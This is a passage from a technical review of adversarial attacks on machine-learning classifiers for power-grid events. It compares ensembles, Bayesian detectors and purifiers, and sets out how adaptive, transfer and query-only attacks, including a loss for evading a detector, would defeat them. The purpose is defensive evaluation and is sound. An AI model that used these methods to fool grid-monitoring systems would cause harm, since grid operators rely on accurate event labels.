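In the white-box setting, both models' AUC dropped close to 0% when the attacker controlled only two or three of the 95 PMUs. An AUC near zero is much worse than guessing and means that the attack had almost completely reversed the order of the two classes. Neither physics-based features nor gradient boosting's greater accuracy gave meaningful protection against this attacker.

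In the gray-box setting, the attacker knows how the operator extracts the features and has past data from the same grid, but does not know the classifier. Bahwal and colleagues simulated this by computing the attack against one model and testing it on the other, with separate training data for each. The attacks still lowered the scores, but less than in the white-box setting, and gradient boosting was more robust than logistic regression. For logistic regression, the score rose and fell irregularly as the attacker gained control of more PMUs. The researchers' explanation is that changes designed for gradient boosting may push logistic regression in the wrong direction.

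The comparison covers only two models, each attacked through the other, so it does not establish that gradient boosting is generally more robust. An attacker who correctly guessed that the operator used gradient boosting could train their own gradient-boosting model and compute the attack on that. Such an attack might transfer much better than one computed on logistic regression. The study does not include this case.

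The attacks were also far less subtle than those on the Riverside classifiers. A mode's strength and frequency could each double. If a PMU under the attacker's control was not among the 20 strongest, the attacker amplified its signal until it was, with no stated upper limit. These limits apply to each feature separately and do not require the altered signals to agree with the network equations or with neighbouring PMUs. A residual check might therefore catch many of these attacks, particularly since losing a generator or a load leaves the lines intact. Bahwal and colleagues tested no detector and list classifiers that can distinguish attacks from genuine events as future work.

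## Ensembles and Bayesian networks

An ensemble combines the answers of several models given the same input, either by majority vote or by averaging their confidence in each class. Engineers already use ensembles to make fault classifiers more accurate. *ProDER* (Efatinasab, Susto and colleagues, 2025), a paper on updating fault classifiers as the grid changes, mentions random forests, gradient boosting and stacking, which combines models of different types.

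An ensemble defence relies on its members making different mistakes, so that a change that fools one leaves the others correct. Not every ensemble has this property. Gradient boosting on modal features sums the outputs of many decision trees, yet Bahwal and colleagues fooled it almost completely.

### A vote among three models

Suppose three classifiers vote on each window, and a transfer attack fools each of them on a share p of the windows. If the classifiers make their errors independently, the chance that at least two of them are wrong is

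3p² (1 − p) + p³

If they share all their errors, the same windows fool all three, and the vote is wrong exactly as often as a single classifier.

| Windows that fool one classifier | Vote wrong, independent errors | Vote wrong, fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 30% |
| 75% | 84.4% | 75% |

If the classifiers' errors are independent, voting nearly eliminates the effect of an attack that rarely transfers, but helps much less against one that transfers 30% of the time. Voting makes the result worse once an attack fools each classifier on more than half of the windows. The 5% and 75% rows roughly match the transfer rates of Tian and colleagues' signal-specific and universal perturbations.

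The calculation assumes that classifiers that make a mistake all choose the same wrong label. With many classes, they may choose different ones, and an operator who saw three different answers would at least know that something was wrong.

### Transfer between PMU event classifiers

The 2025 Riverside study of transferred attacks has the best data on how often different event classifiers share errors. Cheng and colleagues trained five convolutional networks (VGG-13, MobileNetV2, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) on the same 1,204 labelled windows from 40 western PMUs. They used each network's gradients to alter windows with FGSM, DeepFool and C&W, and measured how often the altered windows fooled the other four networks.

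DeepFool transferred best, averaging 27% over the 20 pairs of different networks, compared with 20% for FGSM and 16% for C&W. The table gives the DeepFool results, with a row for each network the researchers attacked and a column for each network they tested on the altered windows.

| Attacked network | VGG-13 | MobileNetV2 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 85.9% | 24.8% | 34.2% | 36.6% | 26.5% |
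| MobileNetV2 | 9.3% | 99.6% | 8.7% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 29.8% | 26.5% | 92.8% | 30.4% | 23.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.6% | 49.9% | 37.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 22.4% | 18.0% | 28.8% | 100% |

Cheng and colleagues point out that these rates are well below those for images, where transfer between architectures can exceed 60%. They suggest that PMU data differs too much from images for the networks' decision boundaries to align as closely. The low average is encouraging for an ensemble, but transfer varied widely with the source network. Examples computed on ResNet-18 transferred better than those from any other network, to every target and under all three attacks, while examples computed on MobileNetV2 rarely transferred.

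The rates can be used to estimate how often a majority vote would be wrong, assuming the networks' errors are independent. Suppose an operator combines VGG-13, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121, and the attacker uses DeepFool on ResNet-18. The examples fool the three networks on 30.6%, 49.9% and 37.7% of windows, an average of 39%. The vote would be wrong on 34%, so it would help very little. If the attacker used MobileNetV2 against an ensemble of VGG-13, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, the average would be 10% and the vote would be wrong on only 3%. But the attacker chooses the substitute, and could train several and keep the one whose examples transfer best.

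The paper reports results only for pairs of networks, so it is unclear whether the networks' errors are independent. Given the three rates for the first ensemble, a majority of its networks could be wrong on anywhere from 9% to 59% of windows, depending on how often the same altered window fools two networks. Cheng and colleagues could calculate the true figure from their existing results by counting how many networks each window fooled.

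It is unclear how far these rates apply to an ensemble, partly because the paper does not state the size of the perturbations in the transfer tests. Larger perturbations generally transfer better, so if ResNet-18 needed larger ones than the other networks, that alone could explain why its examples transferred so well. The study also did not test transfer between two separately trained copies of the same architecture, which is the easiest ensemble to build. The high rate from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 suggests that closely related networks may share many errors, although the rate in the opposite direction was less than half as high.

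### Attacking the whole ensemble

An attacker with access to every model in the ensemble does not need to rely on transfer and can compute one input change against their combined output. How much larger this change must be than one that fools a single model depends on whether the models are sensitive to changes in the same directions.

Suppose three linear models each give the correct label a score of 1, and a change to the input with an L2 norm of 1, in a model's most sensitive direction, reduces that model's score to zero. If all three share that direction, the same change brings them all to the decision boundary, and the ensemble is no harder to fool than one model. If the three directions are at right angles, the attacker has to move by 1 in two of them to overturn a majority vote, which takes a total norm of √2, or about 1.41. If the ensemble averages the scores instead, the attacker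 has to move by 1 in all three directions, which takes a norm of √3, or about 1.73.

Averaging n such linear models, with sensitive directions at right angles to each other, multiplies the required change by √n. Matching the threefold increase that Tian and colleagues achieved by retraining a single network would therefore take nine models. Real networks are not linear, and an ensemble whose members have partly opposing sensitive directions could do better. But networks trained on the same events and labels probably share some sensitive directions, which would reduce the benefit.

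An attacker who doesn't know the members' parameters can query the ensemble, as Cheng and colleagues' best black-box attack does. At each step, the attack adds two directions, each scaled to the same length. It estimates one by querying the target with BitSchedule, the group's 2024 method, and computes the other by running C&W on a substitute ResNet-18. The weight on the substitute's direction is 1 at the first step, 0.37 at the second and 0.14 at the third, so the substitute matters mainly at the start.

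Cheng and colleagues call this attack "ensemble-based", but it combines two estimates of the gradient and uses only one substitute classifier. It therefore provides no evidence on whether examples computed against several classifiers at once transfer better. What it does show is that limited transfer can still save an attacker a lot of work:

| Target | Success, queries only | Success, with ResNet-18 | Average queries, without and with ResNet-18 |
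|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 42.7% | 47.0% | 732 / 669 |
| MobileNetV2 | 57.6% | 64.6% | 615 / 486 |
| DenseNet-121 | 28.6% | 36.2% | 790 / 677 |
| ResNet-50 | 42.7% | 63.4% | 715 / 404 |

The substitute's C&W examples transferred best to ResNet-50, on 50.5% of windows, and worst to VGG-13, on 14.7%. The same method could attack an ensemble without modification, because an ensemble also returns a single answer to each query. Cheng and colleagues did not try this, nor did they test any defence. Building an ensemble to test would take little computing time, since each network took about two hours to train on one graphics card.

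### A voting defence for voltage stability

No published study appears to have tested an ensemble as a defence for a classifier of grid events or power quality disturbances. The closest work concerns voltage stability. *On Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Learning-Based Grid Voltage Stability Assessment*, by Song, Tan and colleagues, considers a neural network that uses one second of bus voltages after a fault to predict whether the grid will remain stable. The data comes from simulations of a standard 39-bus model of the New England grid.

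They first tested adversarial training against six attacks. Training on PGD examples protected the network from the two attacks that produce universal perturbations, but not from some of those that compute a separate change for each input. They consider the universal attacks more credible on a real grid because the attacker need not read the voltages in real time before altering them. An effective attack of either kind generally required control of about half the buses' voltages.

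Song and colleagues then proposed an ensemble whose majority vote should give the correct label even under attack. It detects the attack by measuring how uncertain its members are. They report that this works against both kinds of perturbation. The vote matters because a detector alone, such as FaultGuard's, leaves the operator without a label.

The result may not carry over to event classifiers. The stability network has only two labels, so all ensemble members that misclassify an input give it the same wrong label. With 11 fault types or 17 power quality classes, errors could split among several labels, which would make voting more effective.

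The paper's notation includes a dropout rate, so the ensemble's members are probably versions of one network with different neurons switched off at random. They share most of their weights, so they may also share many of their errors. An attacker who knows that neurons are switched off at random can average the gradients over many random choices of neurons.

### Bayesian neural networks

An ordinary neural network has one fixed value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each, which reflects how uncertain the weights remain after training. To label a window, the operator draws several sets of weights at random, runs the network with each set, and averages the results:

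p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

Here p₁ is the list of confidence values from the first set of weights, and T is the number of sets. The network therefore behaves as an ensemble whose members all come from a single training run.

Bayesian networks are of interest as a defence partly because they can estimate how uncertain their predictions are. An ordinary network can be highly confident in a wrong label. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) reported that several types of Bayesian network were uncertain about adversarial images. An operator could use that uncertainty to reject suspicious windows of grid data.

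There are two common measures of it. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged confidence values:

H(p̄) = −Σ p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ

It is zero when the average puts all its confidence in one class k, and rises as the confidence spreads out. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions:

MI = H(p̄) − [H(p₁) + … + H(p_T)] / T

Mutual information measures how much the sets of weights disagree. Suppose a fault lies near the border between two zones, and every set of weights gives each zone a confidence of 50%. The predictive entropy is 0.69, but the mutual information is zero because all the predictions are the same. If half of the sets were certain of zone 1 and the other half of zone 2, both measures would be 0.69. Mutual information can therefore distinguish a fault that is hard to locate from an input on which the sets of weights disagree. A detector that uses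 it should reject fewer real but ambiguous faults than one that uses predictive entropy.

#### Fault zone prediction

Efatinasab, Sinigaglia and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Fault Zone Prediction in Smart Grids With Bayesian Neural Networks*, used predictive entropy and mutual information to detect attacks on a fault classifier. Their Bayesian network identified the fault zone with up to 95.8% accuracy on untouched data, matching FaultGuard's ordinary network on the same kind of task. Under white-box attacks, the detector distinguished attacked from normal data with a mean accuracy of 89.1% using predictive entropy and 98.1% using mutual information.

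These figures measure detection. The abstract does not report the accuracy of the zone labels under attack, so it gives no evidence that averaging over weights makes the labels more robust. It also does not name the attacks, give their budgets or state whether the attacker averaged gradients over several sets of weights. An attack that uses the gradient from one random set of weights may work poorly on the others, which would make the network seem more robust than it is.

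The advantage of mutual information is consistent with the example of the fault near a border, since many genuine faults may be hard to place. It is less clear how many genuine faults the method rejects. If half of the test data was untouched, an overall accuracy of 98.1% would allow a false rejection rate of up to 3.8%, and 89.1% would allow up to 21.8%. This rate is particularly important because Efatinasab and colleagues present fewer false alarms as one of the method's main benefits.

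*Fortifying smart grid stability* (Efatinasab, Susto and Rampazzo, 2025) applied a similar idea to predicting whether a simulated grid is stable. Its detector combines the two measures and reached an accuracy of 99.4% against modified versions of GAN-GRID, an attack that queries the model. A separate detector trained on adversarial examples reached up to 98.4%. These results also measure detection, and the task uses different data.

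#### Attacks on the uncertainty

An attacker can try to change the label while keeping the uncertainty low. If a perturbation makes every set of weights 99% confident in the same wrong zone, the predictive entropy is only about 0.06 and the mutual information is zero. A detector based on either measure would treat the window as a genuine fault that is easy to classify.

General research on Bayesian networks gives good reason to expect such attacks to succeed. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found that even relatively unsophisticated attacks could succeed against both the averaged labels and detectors based on uncertainty. Some of the networks were trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that usually approximates the distribution of the weights more closely than faster methods do, so poor approximation is unlikely to fully explain the networks'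 vulnerability. Feng and colleagues also found conceptual and experimental errors in earlier papers that had claimed Bayesian networks were inherently robust.

Their experiments did not use grid data, so the Padua fault zone detector might be more robust. But its reported accuracy is evidence of this only if the attacks were designed to fool the detector as well as the classifier. Adding adversarial training to a Bayesian network is also not straightforward. According to *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), standard adversarial training is designed for networks with fixed weights and has no built-in way to protect a full distribution of predictions.

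## Whether the defences were tested with adaptive attacks

The Vanderbilt study showed that replaying old adversarial examples can make a small improvement from retraining look large. Static tests of filters and detectors have the same problem, because an attacker who knows about a filter will use the whole perturbation on changes that the filter doesn't remove.

Suppose a classifier receives two numbers for each event, a slow component x₁ and a fast component x₂, and computes the score

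s = x₁ + 3x₂

Suppose a classifier scores grid events using two features, x₁ and x₂, and a positive score means a fault. The operator adds a filter that sets x₂ to zero. A fault at (0.5, 0) scores 0.5 with or without the filter. Without the filter, the smallest change that brings the score to zero has an L2 norm of 0.16 and is mostly in x₂, the feature to which the classifier is more sensitive. A static test replays a perturbation in that direction against the filtered system. The filter removes most of the perturbation, so its norm must grow to 1.58 before the label changes. An attacker who knows about the filter changes only x₁ and needs a perturbation of 0.5. The filter therefore makes the classifier about three times as hard to fool, but the static test suggests a factor of ten.

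Image researchers learned to distrust static tests after many defences failed. Defensive distillation, an early example, trains a second network to reproduce the first network's confidence values. It appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's new attacks fooled distilled networks every time. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more defences, even though their developers had tried to test them adaptively.

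### What an adequate test requires

To test adversarial training adaptively, the tester has to rerun the attack on the retrained model, using that model's own gradients. The attack needs enough steps to reach the edge of the perturbation budget, and several restarts from different random points in case one search gets stuck.

For a filter g in front of a classifier f, the attacker should maximise L(f(g(x + δ)), y) instead of L(f(x + δ), y). The chain rule gives the gradient through both parts. This gradient is easy to compute for a low-pass filter, because each output is a fixed weighted sum of inputs. Rounding is harder to attack this way because its output stays constant until a value crosses to the next step. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and a gradient attack leaves δ unchanged.

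Athalye and colleagues' solution was backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real filter to compute the label, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The simplest approximation treats the filter's output as equal to its input. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that using BPDA on purifiers assumes purification brings an attacked input close to the clean data. If the purifier changes the input a lot, this approximation may give poor gradients and a weak attack.

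A defence with random steps needs a further change. The diffusion purifier for PMU data adds new noise to every window, so a perturbation that works with one draw of noise may fail with the next. The noise has an L2 norm of about 20 over the whole window, compared with 12 for the FGSM perturbation. The attacker should therefore average the loss over K random draws r₁ to r_K, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

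maximise [L(f(g(x + δ, r₁)), y) + … + L(f(g(x + δ, r_K)), y)] / K over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The tester should then score the result with new draws. The same method applies to Bayesian networks and to ensembles that switch off neurons at random, where r is the choice of weights or neurons.

When a system has a detector, the attacker has to fool two models at once. As *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection* (2024) points out, the detector is itself a classifier and "can be fooled to some extent". Let d be its suspicion score and τ the threshold above which it rejects a window. A joint attack maximises

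L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · max(0, d(x + δ) − τ)

The second term is a penalty that is zero once the detector accepts the window, and λ sets its weight. If λ is too small, the detector rejects the window, and if λ is too large, the label may never change, so the tester should try several values. The attack succeeds only if the label is wrong and the detector accepts the window. For a Bayesian detector, d would be the predictive entropy or the mutual information.

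Even an adaptive attack can fail because of poor settings, so the tester should check that it works. With a very large perturbation budget, it should fool the classifier on nearly every input. An iterative attack should also do at least as much damage as a single-step attack with the same budget. FaultGuard's attacks failed this second check, since the iterative BIM did less damage than the single-step FGSM to its undefended zone classifier. If an attack that only sends queries beats one that uses gradients, the gradients are probably misleading.

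Croce and Hein (2020) automated much of this testing in AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an input as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, one searches for the smallest successful change, and one needs no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case. AutoAttack is still a common benchmark for retrained image classifiers. For purifiers, recent image researchers often run PGD with EOT through the whole purifier, for example with 200 steps and 20 random draws per step.

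### A test of three defences on power quality signals

In *Mitigating Targeted Universal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series Power Quality Disturbances Models* (2023), Khan, Mynuddin and colleagues tested adversarial training, defensive distillation and a form of feature squeezing that smooths each waveform with a moving average. Their classifier, a ResNet-50, is 99.26% accurate on 17 types of signal. The data match the description of Tian and colleagues' dataset.

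The attack is a targeted universal perturbation, a single pattern meant to make signals of one class look like a class the attacker chooses. The algorithm adjusts the limit on the pattern's size until it finds the smallest pattern that fools the network often enough. Khan and colleagues used three levels of visibility, which they set by inspecting the altered waveforms. They tested the defences on the 14 pairs of classes for which the attack worked best.

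The table gives the average fooling rate, meaning the share of signals that the network assigned to the attacker's chosen class. The averages are calculated from the paper's results for the 14 pairs.

| Perturbation | No defence | Adversarial training | Distillation | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least visible | 25.8% | 5.7% | 7.0% | 15.7% |
| Medium | 46.4% | 9.0% | 7.4% | 33.2% |
| Most visible | 61.4% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 52.6% |

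Khan and colleagues conclude that adversarial training was the best defence, but by these averages distillation did about as well and was slightly better at the medium level. They report that adversarial training lowered the fooling rate by an average of 23.73, 31.04 and 42.96 percentage points at the three levels, but averaging the pair-by-pair results gives 20.0, 37.5 and 53.3.

In 14 of the 42 smoothing comparisons, the fooling rate is the same to two decimal places before and after smoothing. A filter that alters every waveform would rarely leave the rate unchanged, so the filter may not have been active in those tests.

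Khan and colleagues do not state whether they recomputed the perturbations for the defended networks. The results suggest that they reused the old ones. For half of the pairs, the most visible perturbation fooled the retrained network less often than the least visible one. For example, when the attack aimed to have normal signals classified as sags, the success rate fell from 1.13% to 0.01% and then to zero as the perturbation grew. An attacker computing new perturbations under a larger limit could always use the smaller perturbation, so the success rate should not fall unless the search fails. The low success rate against distillation is also weak evidence of robustness, given how completely that defence failed on images.

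### The grid studies compared

The table below covers studies that tested a defence, or a design that might serve as one, on event or power quality data. It leaves out Ardito and colleagues, who attacked fault classifiers but tested no defence.

| Study and defence | Model used to compute the attacks | Attacker's knowledge | Steps and restarts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niazazari and Livani, retraining | Attacker's substitute | Black-box, with some event data | One FGSM step, no restarts | Static |
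| Ozdagli and colleagues, retraining | Retrained network | White-box | Search over neuron states instead of gradient steps | Adaptive |
| Tian and colleagues, retraining | Original network for accuracy, retrained networks for size of change | White-box | DeepFool-type, repeats until the label changes | Partly adaptive |
| Khan and colleagues, three defences | Not stated, probably the undefended network | White-box | Not stated | Probably static |
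| Cheng and colleagues, purification | Classifier without the purifier | White-box for the classifier only | FGSM 1, BIM and PGD 100, C&W 50; restarts not stated | Static |
| Efatinasab and colleagues, FaultGuard | Classifier without the detector | White-box for the classifier only | Not stated in the description of the attacks | Static for the detector, unclear for retraining |
| Efatinasab and colleagues, Bayesian network | Not stated in the abstract | White-box | Not stated in the abstract | Unclear |
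| Bahwal and colleagues, physics-based features | Classifier with its feature extraction | White-box, plus a test with a substitute | Repeats until the label changes or a limit | Adaptive in the white-box test |
| Wang and colleagues, adversarial training | None | None | Fixed offsets, noise and replayed data | No optimised attack |

Only Ozdagli and colleagues tested a proposed defence with a fully adaptive attack, and retraining helped only a little. Bahwal and colleagues did not present their features as a defence, but their white-box attack targeted the whole system and fooled it almost completely. Two studies are too few to predict how the other defences would do, especially since the Vanderbilt network was very small. But the large gains in the other studies come from easier tests, or from tests that the papers do not describe fully enough to judge.

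Tian and colleagues' partly adaptive result is more encouraging, because a new attack on the retrained classifier needed a change three times as large as before retraining. For a complete test, they would also need to report accuracy under new attacks at several limits on the size of the change.

The diffusion purifier has the most impressive scores and would be one of the easiest defences to retest. Cheng and colleagues cite Croce and Hein's work on AutoAttack as evidence that purification is generally less effective than adversarial training, but they do not test the purifier with AutoAttack.

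FaultGuard's detector had a particularly easy test because Efatinasab and colleagues trained it on examples computed from the same classifier they later attacked. The test examples therefore probably resembled the training examples closely.

### Diffusion purification under stronger attacks

Diffusion purification on images shows how much a better attack can lower a defence's measured robustness, even after the defence has been tested with adaptive attacks. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* tested DiffPure with gradients through the whole purifier, with AutoAttack, and with BPDA combined with EOT. It reported about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

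*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) repeated the test using PGD with EOT and found robust accuracy of only about 50%. One likely reason for the difference is how each test computed the gradients. DiffPure runs its denoising network many times, and storing every intermediate result takes a lot of memory. The original paper avoided storing them by using the adjoint method, which reconstructs them numerically and can introduce errors. The later test used a shortened version of the denoising process so that it could compute gradients directly.

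The same weakness probably exists on PMU data, but the loss may differ from the roughly 20 points seen on images. At Cheng and colleagues' settings, the noise barely hides the perturbation, although the usual argument for diffusion purification, as *NADD* describes it, is that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked data together. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.082 in the direction of the perturbation, whereas the FGSM perturbation is about 12 long, nearly 150 times as large. The defence therefore depends almost entirely on the denoising network recognising the perturbation as unnatural, and an adaptive attacker would look for a perturbation that the network does not recognise.

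The small amount of training data is another concern. A PMU window has about 19 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, but the PMU training set has only about 1,480 labelled windows, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) finds that diffusion models push unfamiliar images towards the nearest training examples, which may not suit the classifier. If this also happens with grid data, an attacker could exploit it on event types or operating conditions that are rare in the training set.

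The purifier might hold up better on PMU data. The classifier has only four classes, and the group's 2022 attacks suggest that some, such as voltage events and normal operation, are quite far apart. Grid measurements also follow physical patterns across many sensors, so the denoising network may be able to recognise many perturbations that break those patterns.

Testing the PMU purifier with an adaptive attack would take little computing. The purifier runs its network only three times per window, so ordinary backpropagation should work without the adjoint method. Purification takes 18 milliseconds for 40 PMUs. If a pass that also computes gradients takes three times as long, an attack with 100 steps and 20 random draws per step would take under two minutes per window, or about 15 hours for the whole test set. Until someone runs such a test, the F1 scores above 91% apply only to attacks that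 ignore the purifier.

### Would an attacker know the model?

Many of these researchers regard white-box attacks as a worst case that a real control centre is unlikely to face. In their 2024 black-box study, Cheng and colleagues call full access to the model "unrealistic for real-world scenarios", because its architecture and parameters usually stay confidential. Efatinasab and colleagues also think an attacker with only grid data is more realistic. But they note that a manufacturer may disclose the architecture, and that an intruder with access to the system's inputs and outputs could use them to reconstruct the model.

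This argument is reasonable, but it does not support the static tests in the table. In the diffusion experiment, the attacker knows every parameter of the classifier but nothing about the purifier in front of it. An intruder who copied the classifier from a server would probably find the purifier's code there too. A test that represents an attacker without inside knowledge would have to withhold the classifier as well and let the attacker learn from data or queries.

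#### Attacks that use only queries

In a 2024 study, Cheng and colleagues attacked an undefended classifier, the enhanced ResNet-50, to measure what an attacker could do by submitting altered windows of data and seeing the classifier's confidence in each class. The windows came from 40 western phasor measurement units (PMUs), each window containing 57,600 values.

Estimating the gradient one value at a time would take 57,600 queries per step, but the group's BitSchedule method uses 16. It numbers the values in binary, which takes 16 digits. In the first query, it raises every value whose first digit is 1 by 0.01 and lowers the others by 0.01. The second query does the same with the second digit, and so on, so no two values go up and down in the same pattern. BitSchedule then combines the changes in the loss to guess whether to raise or lower each value. Sixteen measurements cannot determine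 57,600 gradients accurately, so it reshuffles the numbering before each step so that the errors don't always affect the same values.

BitSchedule works quickly but tends to stop making progress. With an L2 limit of 20, it fooled the classifier on 32.5% of windows within 10,000 queries and on only 35.6% within 40,000. The hybrid attack therefore switches to a second method, which starts from BitSchedule's unfinished perturbation and explores the classifier's decision boundary. The table gives the hybrid's success rates.

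| Maximum queries per window | L2 limit of 10 | L2 limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13.4% | 34.3% |
| 20,000 | 21.1% | 54.7% |
| 30,000 | 30.2% | 67.2% |
| 40,000 | 39.2% | 73.9% |

The attack is harder without the classifier's parameters, but still feasible. In the group's 2022 white-box tests on a similar dataset, BIM needed perturbations with an average L2 norm of 8.3 to fool the same design on half of the windows. To reach a similar success rate, the hybrid attack needed a perturbation limit of about 20, or 8% of a typical window's norm, and up to 20,000 queries.

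Cheng and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker with a substitute model can often succeed within 1,000 queries, though they allowed perturbations up to twice as large as in 2024. The attacker would train the substitute on leaked or intercepted data, which may be easier to obtain than the classifier.

Sending thousands of queries to a live control centre would still be difficult. The attacker has to resubmit the same event with small alterations, but the grid keeps producing new data. At one label per second, 20,000 queries would take more than five and a half hours, and operators would have dealt with the event by then. A query attack is more plausible against a test system or a vendor's copy of the software. An intruder with a complete copy could extract the parameters and use gradients instead of queries.

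#### Perturbations prepared in advance

A universal perturbation needs no queries during the attack. In Khan and colleagues' tests, the most successful pattern made the undefended network label 90% of normal signals as harmonics with a sag. At the least visible level, it still worked on 66% of them. An operator might then look for a disturbance that did not exist.

Khan and colleagues needed the network's parameters to compute the patterns, so their results do not show what an attacker without them could achieve. Such an attacker might not need the parameters, since Tian and colleagues' universal perturbations transferred well from substitute networks. But those perturbations did not steer the network towards a chosen class. Attacks that do this are harder and may transfer less often.

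Keeping the model secret therefore helps most against perturbations fitted closely to one classifier and one signal, and much less against patterns that exploit something many networks share. It may not help at all against an attacker who can tamper with the training data. Ghasemkhani, Haridas and colleagues did this using a substitute model in *Feature Collusion Attack on PMU Data-driven Event Classification*, and none of the defences here address that threat.

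The query attacks could also test a defence without giving the attacker its parameters or gradients. If the attacker queries the complete system, each output reflects the purifier or detector as well as the classifier, so the attack adapts to the defence. The diffusion purifier might resist this fairly well. Its random noise is about eight times as large as the 0.01 shifts that BitSchedule uses to estimate the gradient, so the attacker would probably have to repeat each query many times and average the outputs. An attacker with a copy of the purifier could do that averaging offline.

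## What the defences cost in clean accuracy

A defence affects every input, and on a real grid nearly all inputs are free of attack. A classifier that loses a few points of clean accuracy can therefore make more mistakes overall than an undefended one, even if the defence stops most attacks. Whether a defence is worth using depends on how this loss compares with the gain in accuracy under attack, and on how often attacks happen.

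### Why robustness can lower accuracy

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across a nearby decision boundary within the budget. Training can reduce boundary error by smoothing the boundaries and moving them away from the data, but a smoother boundary may no longer follow the true division between the classes.

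Their example has a single measurement between 0 and 1. The range is divided into strips as wide as the attacker's budget, labelled "normal" and "fault" in turn. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no errors on clean data, but an attacker can always push the measurement into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always outputs "fault" is wrong half of the time, and an attack can't raise that error because there is no boundary to cross.

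TRADES, a training method from Zhang and colleagues, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when an attack changes the classifier's output. The engineer can choose how much clean accuracy to give up by adjusting the weight of this penalty.

Making a classifier robust can also stop it from using informative features. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a two-class problem with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature indicates the correct label 95% of the time, and a small perturbation cannot reverse it. Each weak feature predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but their average predicts it correctly more than 99% of the time. With 59,040 weak features, the number of values in a western PMU window, the average reaches that accuracy if the correct label shifts each feature's mean by 0.012 and each feature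 has a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.025 can reverse all of these shifts.

Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on clean inputs in this problem. The strong feature is misleading for 5% of inputs, so the classifier must get at least four fifths of those right by following the weak features. If an attacker reverses the weak features of an input whose strong feature is correct, the result looks exactly like a clean input from the other class with a misleading strong feature. The classifier mislabels at least four fifths of such inputs, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. A classifier that used only the strong feature would score 95% with or without the attack.

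The example assumes that the weak features vary independently. PMU measurements are strongly correlated, so combining many small differences between event types may improve accuracy less than it does in the example.

The accuracy loss that Tian and colleagues measured may instead come partly from overfitting to their fixed set of attacked signals. Filters lower accuracy by removing part of the event.

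### Is the loss unavoidable?

Tsipras and colleagues proved that the trade-off is unavoidable on their constructed data, but real data may not have the same structure. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, 2020) proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever inputs from different classes are at least twice the budget apart. Four image datasets met this condition, apart from a few duplicated or noisy images. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images with different labels differed by 0.212 in L-infinity norm, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031.

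Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to training methods that generalise poorly to new images. Adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, improved both clean and robust accuracy for two of the methods they tested.

Some grid classes are probably closer together. A sag becomes an interruption when the remaining voltage falls below 10% of normal, so two nearly identical waveforms can have different labels. An attacker can always exploit such borderline cases, but they need not reduce clean accuracy much, because a robust classifier can leave the boundary roughly where it was.

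A recent theorem supports this for two-class problems. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compared the most robust classifier with the most accurate one, with no limit on the complexity of either. The distance between their boundaries is at most proportional to the budget ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners. This is consistent with Tsipras and colleagues' theorem because Morris and colleagues assume that all features vary continuously, while the strong feature in the earlier example takes only two values.

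The result limits how far the boundary moves but doesn't directly limit the number of extra errors. With only ten inputs and a budget of 0.05, it also requires at least on the order of 10¹⁹ samples.

A shortage of data may be the main obstacle for grid classifiers. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists but no training method can reliably find it. Each input has several large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature that reveals the label. The large features also determine the label, but through an arbitrary rule, so learning the label for one combination gives no information about the others. A classifier can easily reach 100% clean accuracy by using the tiny feature, but an attacker can easily erase that feature.

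The Riverside purification study used about 1,480 training examples. With a training set that size, 17 large features are enough to create this problem. Those features have 131,072 possible combinations, and the training data covers about 1% of them at most. A robust classifier can only guess the rest, so its robust accuracy averages less than 51%. Grid events follow physical patterns, so learning to classify them robustly should be easier than this. But Prach and Lampert also found that the amount of training data was the main factor in robust performance on real image datasets.

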